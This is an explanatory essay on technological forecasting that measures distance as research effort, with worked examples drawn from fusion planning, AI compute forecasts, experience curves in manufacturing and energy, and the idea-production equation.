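# Measuring technological distance in research effort rather than calendar years

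## Basic terms and how effort converts into dates

Technological forecasting means estimating when people will have a technology that does not exist yet. Forecasters usually answer with a date or a number of years, such as fusion power by 2050 or human-level AI in twenty years. Such an answer combines a belief about how far away the technology is, meaning how much research remains before it works, with a belief about how soon that research will get done. The second belief depends on how many people work on the problem, what they can spend, and whether those numbers are rising or falling. Two forecasters can agree on how much research remains and still name dates decades apart, because one expects a funding boom and the other a freeze. They can also name the same year while disagreeing about both the amount of research left and how fast it will get done.

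*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a study of past AI predictions, found evidence for the folk theorem that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. If forecasters a generation apart both say "twenty years", the problem may have turned out harder than the first group thought, the money may never have come, or neither group may have had any particular amount of research in mind. A listener can't tell these cases apart from the number of years alone.

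### Terms and units

Research effort is the labour, money, computation or production experience that people put into developing a technology. The requirement is the total research effort needed to achieve a capability, and the remaining distance is the requirement minus the effort already spent. The input path is the amount of research effort people put in during each future year. The forecast date is the year in which the cumulative effort along the input path first covers the remaining distance. Anyone who gives a date has therefore assumed something about both the remaining distance and the input path, even if only that things will go on as they are. A conditional forecast states the input path and lets the date depend on it.

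The requirement and the remaining distance are stocks, amounts that accumulate over time. The input path is a flow, an amount per year. The two are easy to confuse because a researcher-year has "year" in its name but measures work, namely the work one researcher does in a year. A field of 500 researchers does 500 researcher-years of work each year. Statistical offices count research labour in much the same way. Statistics Finland's *R&D in full-time equivalents (FTE)* defines its unit as one year of full-time work, including holidays, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one.

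Stocks and flows are also easy to confuse in computing. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and the number of FLOP in a training run is a stock. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware and is a flow. The European Union's AI Act uses the stock. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Hardware that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s would take nearly four months to reach that threshold, and hardware ten times as fast would take about twelve days, but the presumption applies to both models.

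Research effort can be measured in four units. Cumulative production is everything an industry has made so far, used on the theory that producers learn by making things (the experience curve). Researcher-years, or the money that pays for them, measure the labor that goes into research. Physical compute is the number of operations computers perform, for instance to train a model. Effective compute multiplies physical compute by a factor for how much algorithms have improved since a base year.

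Researcher-years have become harder to count because AI systems now do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats how research effort responds to more capable AI as the hardest of its three terms to measure. Outsiders have almost no data on what laboratories spend on running models, as opposed to training them, and counting human researchers leaves out that part of the effort.

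Economists use "technological distance" to mean how different two firms' technologies are, which they often judge from the firms' patents. Oikawa surveys these measures in the *Public Policy Review*. They compare existing firms and do not measure how much work an unbuilt technology needs.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability needs 10,000 more researcher-years and 500 people work on it. If the field never grows, the work takes 10,000 divided by 500, or 20 years. If the field grows by 20% a year, it has 600 people in the second year, 720 in the third and about 2,150 in the ninth. The running total passes 10,000 researcher-years late in the ninth year, so the same distance takes about 9 years.

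Suppose the capability actually needs 20,000 researcher-years, 10,000 more than everyone estimated. The field that never grows would then take 40 years to reach it, and the growing field about 12. The first forecast would be 20 years too early, and the second about three.

For a field with N people in its first year, yearly growth g and remaining distance R, the time T in years comes from

$$N\,\frac{(1+g)^T-1}{g}=R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{\ln(1+gR/N)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

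The distance appears inside a logarithm, so doubling it never adds more than the time the field takes to double in size, which is 3.8 years at 20% growth. The table gives the years a field of 500 people needs, rounded to whole years.

| Growth per year | 10,000 researcher-years | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 10% | 12 | 17 | 32 |
| 20% | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| 40% | 7 | 8 | 13 |

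A forecaster who expects fast growth can be wrong about the distance by a factor of ten and still be wrong about the date by only a decade or so. But the date then depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the field grows by 20% a year for five years and then stays at about 1,040 people. The 10,000 researcher-years would take 11 years, compared with 9 under continued growth, and the 20,000 would take about 21 instead of 12. A budget decision could cause this delay without any change in the estimated distance. If the field instead shrinks by 6% a year from the start, it will only ever do about 8,300 researcher-years of work, so the capability never arrives.

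When effort grows each year, the first half of the work takes longer than the second. The field that grows at 20% needs six years for the first 5,000 researcher-years and less than three for the rest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a more extreme case. In the model, compute doubles every six months and better AI also speeds up the research, so the capability index takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and about 3 more to reach the end. Those figures follow from assumed parameters, not measurements.

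The worked example assumes that researcher-years add up, so 500 people working for 20 years do as much as 10,000 people working for one year. Few research managers would believe that. The *Prizes* model drops the equivalent assumption for compute. In that model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

### Fusion power on five budgets

The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) planned fusion power in almost exactly these terms. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) separates "policy variables" such as funding, which other people would decide, from "technical variables", the results of the physics and engineering. The plan sets out five paths, called Logics, to a demonstration power plant, and counts costs from fiscal year 1978 to the plant's first operation.

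| Path | Demonstration plant | Total cost, billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | might never come | none given |
| II. Moderately expanding | early 21st century (costed to 2005) | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the total cost changes by about 10% while the date moves by a decade or more. The three plans therefore require nearly the same total spending, spread over different periods. The slowest of them costs slightly more because the programme has to cover its running costs for longer. Logic V costs a third more than Logic IV and gains only a few years. Much of the extra money would have gone into building facilities for alternative reactor designs, on which ERDA planned to spend more than twice as much as under Logic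 IV. The total requirement therefore depended somewhat on the pace of the programme, since going faster than a certain speed raised the cost.

Uncertainty about the distance mattered too. ERDA thought the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic design, was the most promising. Under Logic III, it would lead to a demonstration plant in 1998 on the reference assumptions, in 1995 if the physics and engineering went well, and in 2005 if they went badly. That ten-year spread is about as large as the gap between Logics II and IV.

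The government followed a course closer to Logic I. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but the government never carried out the law (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). Logic III called for $746 million in 1978 dollars for fiscal year 1990. The actual budget was $318 million in 1990 dollars, which were worth less. Dean is hardly a neutral source, since he chaired the task force that planned the programme in 1976, but the comparison rests on budget figures and not on his opinion. No demonstration plant opened in 1998, so the projected date was wrong. The estimate of roughly $15 billion remains untested because the United States never followed the spending path that went with it.

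### The same split in forecasts about AI

Many AI forecasts estimate the resources a system requires separately from the date when those resources will be available. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes one family of models that project when available computing resources will match some anchor, typically an estimate of what the brain computes. The best-known example is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. Separately, she asked when a developer could afford that much, given better algorithms, falling prices and growing budgets. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* also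 combines one compute requirement with projections for the inputs.

Cotra gave the compute requirement as a probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that a developer can afford the required compute by that year. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* points out that such a distribution can also reserve some probability for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough.

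One of Cotra's candidate requirements, based on what a brain computes while a child grows up, had a median of about 10^28 FLOP. Another, based on all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, came to about 10^41 FLOP, ten trillion times as much. Yet her model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, only two decades apart, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the requirement, as in the worked example. The 90% date fell somewhere after 2100, partly because Cotra assumed that computing prices would eventually stop falling and spending would hit a ceiling, after which a much larger requirement would again mean a much longer wait.

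*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the results of running Cotra's model on input paths predicted in a forecasting tournament. The forecasters' own dates for transformative AI were later than the dates the model produced from their inputs. They presumably assumed a larger requirement than Cotra did, or doubted that compute was the limiting factor.

Changing only the input path can move a forecast AI date by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated when AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month. The estimate was 2029 when the past trend was extrapolated, but 2033 under OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. The delays were longer for harder milestones, just as the freeze in the worked example delayed the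 20,000 researcher-year project more than the smaller one.

Surveys tend to specify the input path only in the detailed wording of their questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This input path is vague, since it fits both a field that doubles every two years and one that doesn't grow. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A similar question about automating every occupation did not include the assumption, and its 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they mention the missing assumption as one possible reason, along with differences in how people understood the two questions.

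The same survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least, but they rated all five effects as substantial. The survey's questions about dates, however, did not specify what inputs to expect.

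Converting an estimate of distance into a date requires an assumption about how effort will grow. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, asked colleagues how much of the distance to human-level ability their fields had covered in twenty years. His *AI Progress Estimate* reports typical answers of 5 to 10% and concludes that, at current rates, there was probably at least a century to go. Simple division gives another 180 to 380 years. But if the percentages measure effort, and effort had been growing by 5% a year and continued to do so, the same answers imply roughly 40 to 50 years.

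The shorter figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hanson and the colleagues he first asked had noticed no acceleration. If effort had been growing and each unit of it had produced the same amount of progress, progress should have sped up. Either effort in those fields had been flat, or each step had taken more work than the one before. If effort had been flat, a funding boom would have brought the date much nearer, but if each step had taken more work, the fields needed growing effort just to maintain their pace.

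## Cumulative production and the experience curve

In manufacturing, each step in cutting costs usually takes more work than the one before. For many products, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage each time the total number made doubles. An aircraft maker that saves 20% by going from 100 aircraft to 200 must build another 200 to save the next 20%, and 400 more for the 20% after that. This pattern, called the experience curve, lets forecasters use cumulative production as a measure of the effort behind a technology. Cumulative production has a longer history in forecasting than any other measure of effort.

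Theodore Wright described the pattern, now called Wright's law, in 1936. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1967 thesis, his hypothesis concerned the cumulative average labour cost, which is the average over all the airplanes made so far. Later studies mostly use the cost of the latest units. Wright was careful not to call the pattern a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, and he proposed three different explanations for it. His caution was sensible, because the curve relates cost to output without showing what brought the cost down.

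### How much production a price target takes

In symbols, the experience curve is

$$\log c=\log c_0-b\,\log Z,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c=c_0Z^{-b},$$

where c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply costs fall. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and the percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. Early studies put it at about 20%, which corresponds to b = 0.32. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, suspect that this figure owed a lot to which products people had chosen to study. In their own data, solar modules have a learning rate of 23% and wind turbines one of about 5%.

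A forecaster can invert the formula to calculate how much an industry must produce before its product reaches a given price. Suppose a product's price must fall to a tenth of its current level before the product is useful for some purpose, and cumulative production doubles every three years.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Increase in cumulative production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.2 | 18,000-fold | 43 |
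| 20% | 10.3 | 1,300-fold | 31 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 260-fold | 24 |

A learning rate of 15% rather than 25% multiplies the required cumulative production by about seventy but delays the date by less than twenty years. As in the example with researcher-years, the delay is this short only while production keeps growing. If production stopped growing, the time needed would also differ by a factor of almost seventy.

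### Sahal's equivalence

The main rival to the experience curve is the time trend, or generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production or spending. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed that the two rules give identical results whenever production grows at a steady rate.

The derivation takes two lines. Let cumulative production grow exponentially at a rate r, so that Z = Z₀e^(rt). Putting this into the experience curve gives

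$$c=c_0\left(Z_0e^{rt}\right)^{-b}=\left(c_0Z_0^{-b}\right)e^{-brt}.$$

The bracket is a constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate m = br. With a learning rate of 20% and a doubling every three years, b is 0.322 and r is 0.231, and cost falls by about 7% a year. A plot of that industry's costs against time would show a perfect time trend.

The same algebra can also produce an experience curve when production has no effect on costs. Suppose costs fall by 7% a year for reasons that have nothing to do with production, such as better materials from another industry, while production happens to double every three years. Plotting cost against cumulative production would then give a perfect experience curve with b = m/r and a learning rate of 20%. However long the record and however good the fit, the curve could not show whether making more units would make costs fall faster.

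The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every 18 months, the experience curve implies that costs will fall by 14% a year, while the time trend still implies 7%. If annual output instead stays at its current level, cumulative production takes almost five years to double and nearly ten more to double again. After 15 years, cost would be 36% lower on the experience curve and 67% lower on the time trend.

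### Hindcasting tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large comparison of such rules. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors. They then tested the rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule only to data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what had happened.

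The study compared six rules for forecasting cost: the time trend, the experience curve, the experience curve with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual output (economies of scale), a combination of annual and cumulative output, and a combination of cumulative output and time proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but forecast badly, so the study left it out of the ranking. The experience curve ranked first, with the time trend close behind. Annual output alone did worse over short periods, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information beyond the scale of current output.

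But the choice of rule made little difference. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another. Nagy and colleagues attributed the rules' similar performance to Sahal's equivalence. In almost every industry, production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured value of b was close to m/r. Their database had too few industries with irregular growth to distinguish the rules. They suspected that the time trend would do worse over longer periods, because information technology has improved at an accelerating rate over long spans.

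How large an error should a forecaster expect? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered this for the time trend, using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shock stays in the level for good. Lafond and colleagues then did the same for the experience curve with 51 of those technologies. If σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the data, the expected squared error in log cost is

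$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\ \text{(time trend)},\qquad \sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{r_p^2+s^2}\right)\ \text{(experience curve)}.$$

The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The term with τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope on limited data, and it soon dominates. With five yearly changes to learn from, a 20-year time-trend forecast has an error of 20 units from future shocks and 80 from the badly estimated slope. With 40 yearly changes the slope contributes only 10. (A refinement for shocks that partly carry over into the next year makes these errors somewhat larger.)

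In the experience-curve formula, r_p and r_f are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and s measures how much growth varied in the past. If production has always grown at the same rate and continues to do so, the extra fraction equals one and the two formulas agree. If past growth was irregular, s is large and the error shrinks, because booms and collapses in output make it much easier to estimate how cost responds to it. But if growth was steady and then doubles, the slope's contribution to the squared error quadruples. The experience curve is therefore least reliable when an industry with a smooth history is about to expand much faster, which is when a planner would most like to use it.

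Cumulative production rarely grows irregularly, because adding up each year's output smooths out the fluctuations. If an industry's output grows by 10% a year on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points around that rate, a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues implies that the growth of its cumulative production would swing by only about 2 points. In the record for primary aluminium, growth in annual output had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, compared with 4 for growth in cumulative output. Even in an industry with large business cycles, cumulative production can therefore track calendar time closely.

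The hindcasts used six years of data at a time and extended up to 20 years ahead. When one rule missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The experience curve did slightly better, mostly at long horizons, where there were few forecasts to judge by. It was also given the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found the experience curve far better, but the larger dataset did not confirm this.

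The match is close for solar modules. Multiplying the estimated b by the growth rate of cumulative production gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1209, and the cost record alone gives 0.1213. For milk, the fitted number may mean little. The dairy measure improved by 2% a year while cumulative milk production grew by 0.7%, which implies a learning rate of 83%, with one doubling of cumulative production per century. Lafond and colleagues attribute such extreme values to the way they estimated production from before the records began. In any case, it is hard to believe that past milk production caused the improvement.

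The sample is also biased, because most of the data come from published experience curves, and people tend to publish curves that slope downwards. Our World in Data states that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles and fridges as examples. A forecaster who applies an average learning rate to a new product therefore assumes that it will be one of the products that improve.

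### The Second World War as a natural experiment

To tell the rules apart, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American war production, which they studied in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then output levelled off and fell. Demand depended on the fighting and very little on price. In 1940 the War Production Board had twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

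Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the method. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour per car continued to fall throughout, roughly in a straight line against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. If economies of scale had been doing the work, costs should have risen when monthly output collapsed. One product cannot settle whether experience or the passing of time mattered more, so they pooled three large sets of data and estimated both effects at once:

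$$\Delta\log c=-a-b\,\Delta\log Z.$$

The constant a is the monthly fall in cost that occurs regardless of production, and b is the effect of experience. The table converts the estimates of b into learning rates.

| Data | Series | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Time trend's share of the cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
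| Unit costs of munitions, early and late in the war | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in branches of the War Department | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The labour figures came from earlier studies of ships and aircraft and from Ford's archives. The unit costs came from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports that experience and outside progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions".

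The result for labour hours is the most solid statistically of the three. It held up when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let each product have its own time trend. With the same change, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margins of error were wide. But labour hours are only part of the cost, and factories can reduce them by buying machines. An early study of Liberty ships, the mass-produced American cargo ships, attributed the large fall in hours per ship to learning. Thompson later collected better figures on shipyard equipment and found that most of the gain came from added capital.

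Prewar production is another source of uncertainty. For aircraft, the researchers assumed that earlier experience amounted to about 20% of wartime output, since the country had made roughly 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Their assumptions for other products relied more on guesswork. Different assumptions often gave the time trend a larger share, but raising it above about 70% required implausible figures.

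In the labour data, the time trend alone comes to about 23% a year, nearly twice the rate at which solar modules have become cheaper. Progress that fast probably came partly from effort that the regression attributed to time. Federal research grew very quickly during the war, but the study had no monthly research figures for individual products, so the regression could not separate research from other causes.

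An even split between experience and time changes forecasts. In the earlier example of an industry with a 20% learning rate whose annual output stops growing, cost would be about 54% lower after 15 years if experience and time each accounted for half of its past cost decline. The pure experience curve predicts a 36% drop and the pure time trend 67%. Buying more of a product would still make it cheaper, but a government that relied on the fitted 20% learning rate would expect about twice the actual effect. The split also varies a good deal between products. Kazuhiro Mishina's study of the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing when the factory cut output.

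### Nordhaus's critique and reverse causality

In ordinary markets cheaper products sell better. Cumulative production may therefore rise because cost has fallen, and an experience curve would appear even if making things taught the makers nothing. Nordhaus set out the problem in a small model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer restate. Cost falls by a each year regardless of production and also responds to experience with exponent b. Demand grows by d a year on its own and by a further ε per cent for each 1% fall in price. An analyst who ignores the time trend and fits a simple experience curve will then measure a slope of

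$$\hat b=\frac{a+bd}{d+\varepsilon a}.$$

This equals the true b if a is zero, that is, if only experience lowers cost. Suppose instead that experience has no effect, so b is zero, while cost falls by 4% a year for outside reasons, demand grows by 10% a year and ε is 1. The measured slope is then 0.04/0.14, or 0.29, which corresponds to a learning rate of 18%. The result looks like an ordinary experience curve, but subsidizing a doubling of production would not lower the cost.

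A regression that includes both time and experience cannot separate their effects when both have grown smoothly, and tiny changes in the sample can greatly change the estimates. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some experience coefficients by more than a factor of ten. The wartime estimates for individual products mostly stayed near their original values when a time trend was added, because production had been so irregular.

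Correcting for reverse causality can raise an estimated learning rate as well as lower it. Witajewski-Baltvilks, in *Bending the learning curve*, allowed for the effect of cost on demand and concluded that the learning rate for solar power should be revised upward. Reverse causality therefore does not justify cutting every published learning rate by a standard amount.

### Improvement without production

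Another objection to the experience curve is that technologies can improve before anyone sells them. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee documented substantial technical progress in technologies with no commercial production. The experience curve can't explain this progress, because cumulative production is zero or close to it. Magee and other colleagues also found technologies whose costs fell exponentially although their patent output, used as a measure of experience, did not grow exponentially. Funk and Magee take this kind of evidence as a reason to prefer the time trend. It could equally be a reason to count research, since laboratories were presumably doing research while performance improved.

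An ordinary experience curve may also reflect the effects of research. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen studied a large chemical producer and found that costs tracked production most closely for products that had their own research projects on the manufacturing process. They argued that managers have more reason to fund research into making a product cheaply when they expect to sell a lot of it, which would explain why costs fall as production rises.

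Energy economists deal with this by adding accumulated research spending as a second variable. The two-factor learning curve is

$$\log c=\log c_0-b\,\log Z-k\,\log K,$$

where K is the stock of research, usually past spending with older spending counting for less, and k measures how strongly cost responds to it. Suppose that doubling production lowers cost by 10% and doubling the research stock lowers it by another 10%. If production doubles every three years and research every six, an analyst who leaves out research will report a learning rate of about 15%. A programme that doubled production without any new research would then disappoint, since it would lower cost by only 10%.

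The two-factor curve treats factories and laboratories as separate sources of progress, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to plan spending. It also has an extra number to estimate from the same short records, and research budgets often grow along with sales. When Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist added a time trend to such curves for renewable energy, the trend tended to absorb the effect of research and left the effect of production fairly stable. The calendar can thus stand in for research just as it can for production. (AI trends face the same difficulty, because computing power and spending have grown so steadily.)

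### Solar, wind and coal

Using a single learning rate also assumes that every part of the cost responds to experience. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) breaks down the cost of American coal power since 1882. Plant construction costs fell until 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Even if construction costs started falling again, the electricity could not cost less than the coal used to generate it.

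Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found a similar floor under the cost of wind power, using data from more than sixty countries. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. One plausible reason is that bigger turbines are harder to put up. If these trends last, the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. No amount of cumulative production would then bring it down to $30, whereas a simple experience curve would give a finite amount. They found no such floor for solar power, where the costs of modules and other investment costs have both fallen by about 12% a year.

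Solar deployment must also slow down eventually, and then the forecasts from the experience curve and the time trend will diverge. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. The time trend puts solar power at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while the experience curve, under plausible paths of slower deployment, gives $12 to $15. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not test the two methods against each other on the global data because two short series were too little for a meaningful test. They call the best method "an open question".

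They did make good use of the experience curve's dependence on production when they compared their forecasts with some 570 scenarios from climate-policy models. Some of these scenarios had less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. Comparing costs directly would have mixed errors about deployment with errors about how cost responds to it, so they forecast the cost implied by each scenario's own deployment. For solar, 85% of the scenarios still had costs above the median forecast. Most of that gap came from scenarios that started from outdated, overly high prices, and correcting those starting prices largely closed it.

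Predicting a date from an experience curve also requires a forecast of production. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast production with S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. Their 90% range for world solar generation in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, its range would span four doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, cost at the low end of that production range would be 2.4 times the cost at the high end, even if the forecaster knew the learning rate exactly.

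### Before the first unit exists

The experience curve describes costs only from the first unit onward. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to fusion, which has no commercial plants, and so has to supply the cost of the first unit as an input. At a learning rate of 20%, the tenth plant would cost about 48% as much as the first, whether the first costs $5 billion or $50 billion and whether it opens in 2035 or 2085. The formula cannot predict the first plant's cost or opening date, because the logarithm is undefined at zero cumulative production.

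Some parts of an unfinished technology may already have a production record. The fusion standard applies learning to parts that manufacturers can make in quantity, such as magnet modules, pulsed-power equipment and standardised buildings. If cost is the obstacle, a forecaster could use experience curves to estimate when such parts will be cheap enough for a working plant. If nobody knows how to keep the plasma stable, cheaper magnets might let researchers afford more experiments, but the learning rate for magnets can't be used to estimate how many experiments are needed.

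Jovanovic (1995) writes that economists usually attribute invention to research and development, and improvement to experience. He adds that the gains from improving any single process can reach several hundred per cent but probably have a limit. The databases used in the hindcasting tests cover only improvement, because every product in them had already reached the market and technologies that researchers gave up on were never included. Even a perfect experience curve for all 62 technologies would therefore not show how often attempts at invention fail.

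Experience curves offer a precedent for measuring progress in doublings of effort, but they also show that a long, smooth trend may fit several causes equally well. They cannot be used to estimate how much effort a capability that does not yet exist will require. In ERDA's fusion plan, reaching a first demonstration plant would cost roughly $15 billion, all of it spent before an experience curve for fusion plants could begin.

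## Researcher-years and why they do not simply add up

Before a technology has a first unit, most of the effort behind it is research, and the obvious way to count research is in researcher-years. Economists have a standard equation for what research produces. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer chips, crops, medicine and software:

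$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}.$$

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, a staff of constant size produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, it produces the same absolute improvement every year, so the percentage shrinks. If β is 3 and staff can work in parallel without loss, each doubling of A takes eight times as much work as the one before.

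The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the rate by only 41%, and if λ is 0, it has no effect. Economists call the shortfall when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes". Two laboratories may make the same discovery in the same month, or one may have to wait for the other's results. Some experiments take a year however many people run them.

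### What does add up

Anyone who wants to know how much research a capability needs has to solve the equation for the total. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out the steps. Moving every A to the left gives

$$A^{\beta-1}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta L^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β grows. Adding up both sides from the start of the research until year T gives

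$$A(T)^{\beta}-A(0)^{\beta}=\beta\theta\int_0^T L(t)^{\lambda}\,dt.$$

For a given starting point and target, everything outside the integral is fixed, so reaching the target requires a fixed total of L^λ, summed over the years. If λ is 1, that total is a number of researcher-years. If λ is 0, L^λ equals 1 however many researchers there are, and the total is a number of years. For any value in between, neither researcher-years nor calendar years measures the distance correctly.

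Suppose λ is 0.5 and 100 people would need 10 years to develop something. The square root of 100 is 10, so the team contributes 10 units a year and the project requires 100 units. A team of 400 contributes 20 units a year and finishes in 5 years. The small team uses 1,000 researcher-years and the large one 2,000 for the same result. The table shows how long teams of different sizes would take under different values of λ, with total researcher-years in brackets.

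| Team | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 years (1,000) | 20 years (500) | 13 years (330) | 10 years (250) |
| 100 | 10 years (1,000) | 10 years (1,000) | 10 years (1,000) | 10 years (1,000) |
| 400 | 2.5 years (1,000) | 5 years (2,000) | 7.6 years (3,000) | 10 years (4,000) |
| 1,600 | 7.5 months (1,000) | 2.5 years (4,000) | 5.7 years (9,200) | 10 years (16,000) |

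A forecaster who says a capability is 1,000 researcher-years away should therefore also state the size of the team, unless λ is close to 1.

A low λ also lengthens the growing field's wait in the earlier example, where a field with 500 people and 10,000 researcher-years to go would take 20 years without growth and about 9 years with growth of 20% a year. That calculation assumed that λ was 1. If a constant staff of 500 would still need 20 years, the growing field takes about 12 years if λ is 0.5 and about 15 if λ is 0.2. Mistakes about the distance also matter more when λ is low. Doubling the requirement adds about 3 years to the growing field's wait if λ is 1, nearly 6 if λ is 0.5, and about 10 if λ is 0.2.

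β matters when a forecaster infers the remaining effort from past progress, but not once someone has estimated the requirement directly. A field that started near zero and has reached half its target level has done half of the work if β is 1, and an eighth if β is 3. The estimates that Hanson collected from AI researchers, who thought their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, are ambiguous for the same reason. If β is 2, a field that is 10% of the way there has done 1% of the work.

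### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, which is the number the budget could have hired. They then divided the technology's growth rate by this number and called the result research productivity.

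The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Chip density doubled some twenty times over the period, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. A forecaster who assumed in 1971 that a constant staff could maintain the trend would have made small errors at first and large ones later.

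Crops are convenient to study because an ear of corn is much the same product as it was fifty years ago. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a literature review from What's New Under the Sun, yields of corn and soybeans have grown at a fairly steady rate, while research on breeding and engineering better plants has grown more than 20-fold. Including research on pesticides and fertilisers, which started from a larger base, brings the increase down to about 6-fold. Cotton and wheat fit the pattern less well, because for long periods their yields grew steadily with a roughly constant amount of research.

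Bloom and colleagues needed a different measure for medicine because it is hard to tell which disease research money was spent on. They counted the clinical trials and journal articles on each disease and compared them with the years of life saved per 100,000 people. The return on each trial or article sometimes held steady or rose before about 1990, but it fell over the long run.

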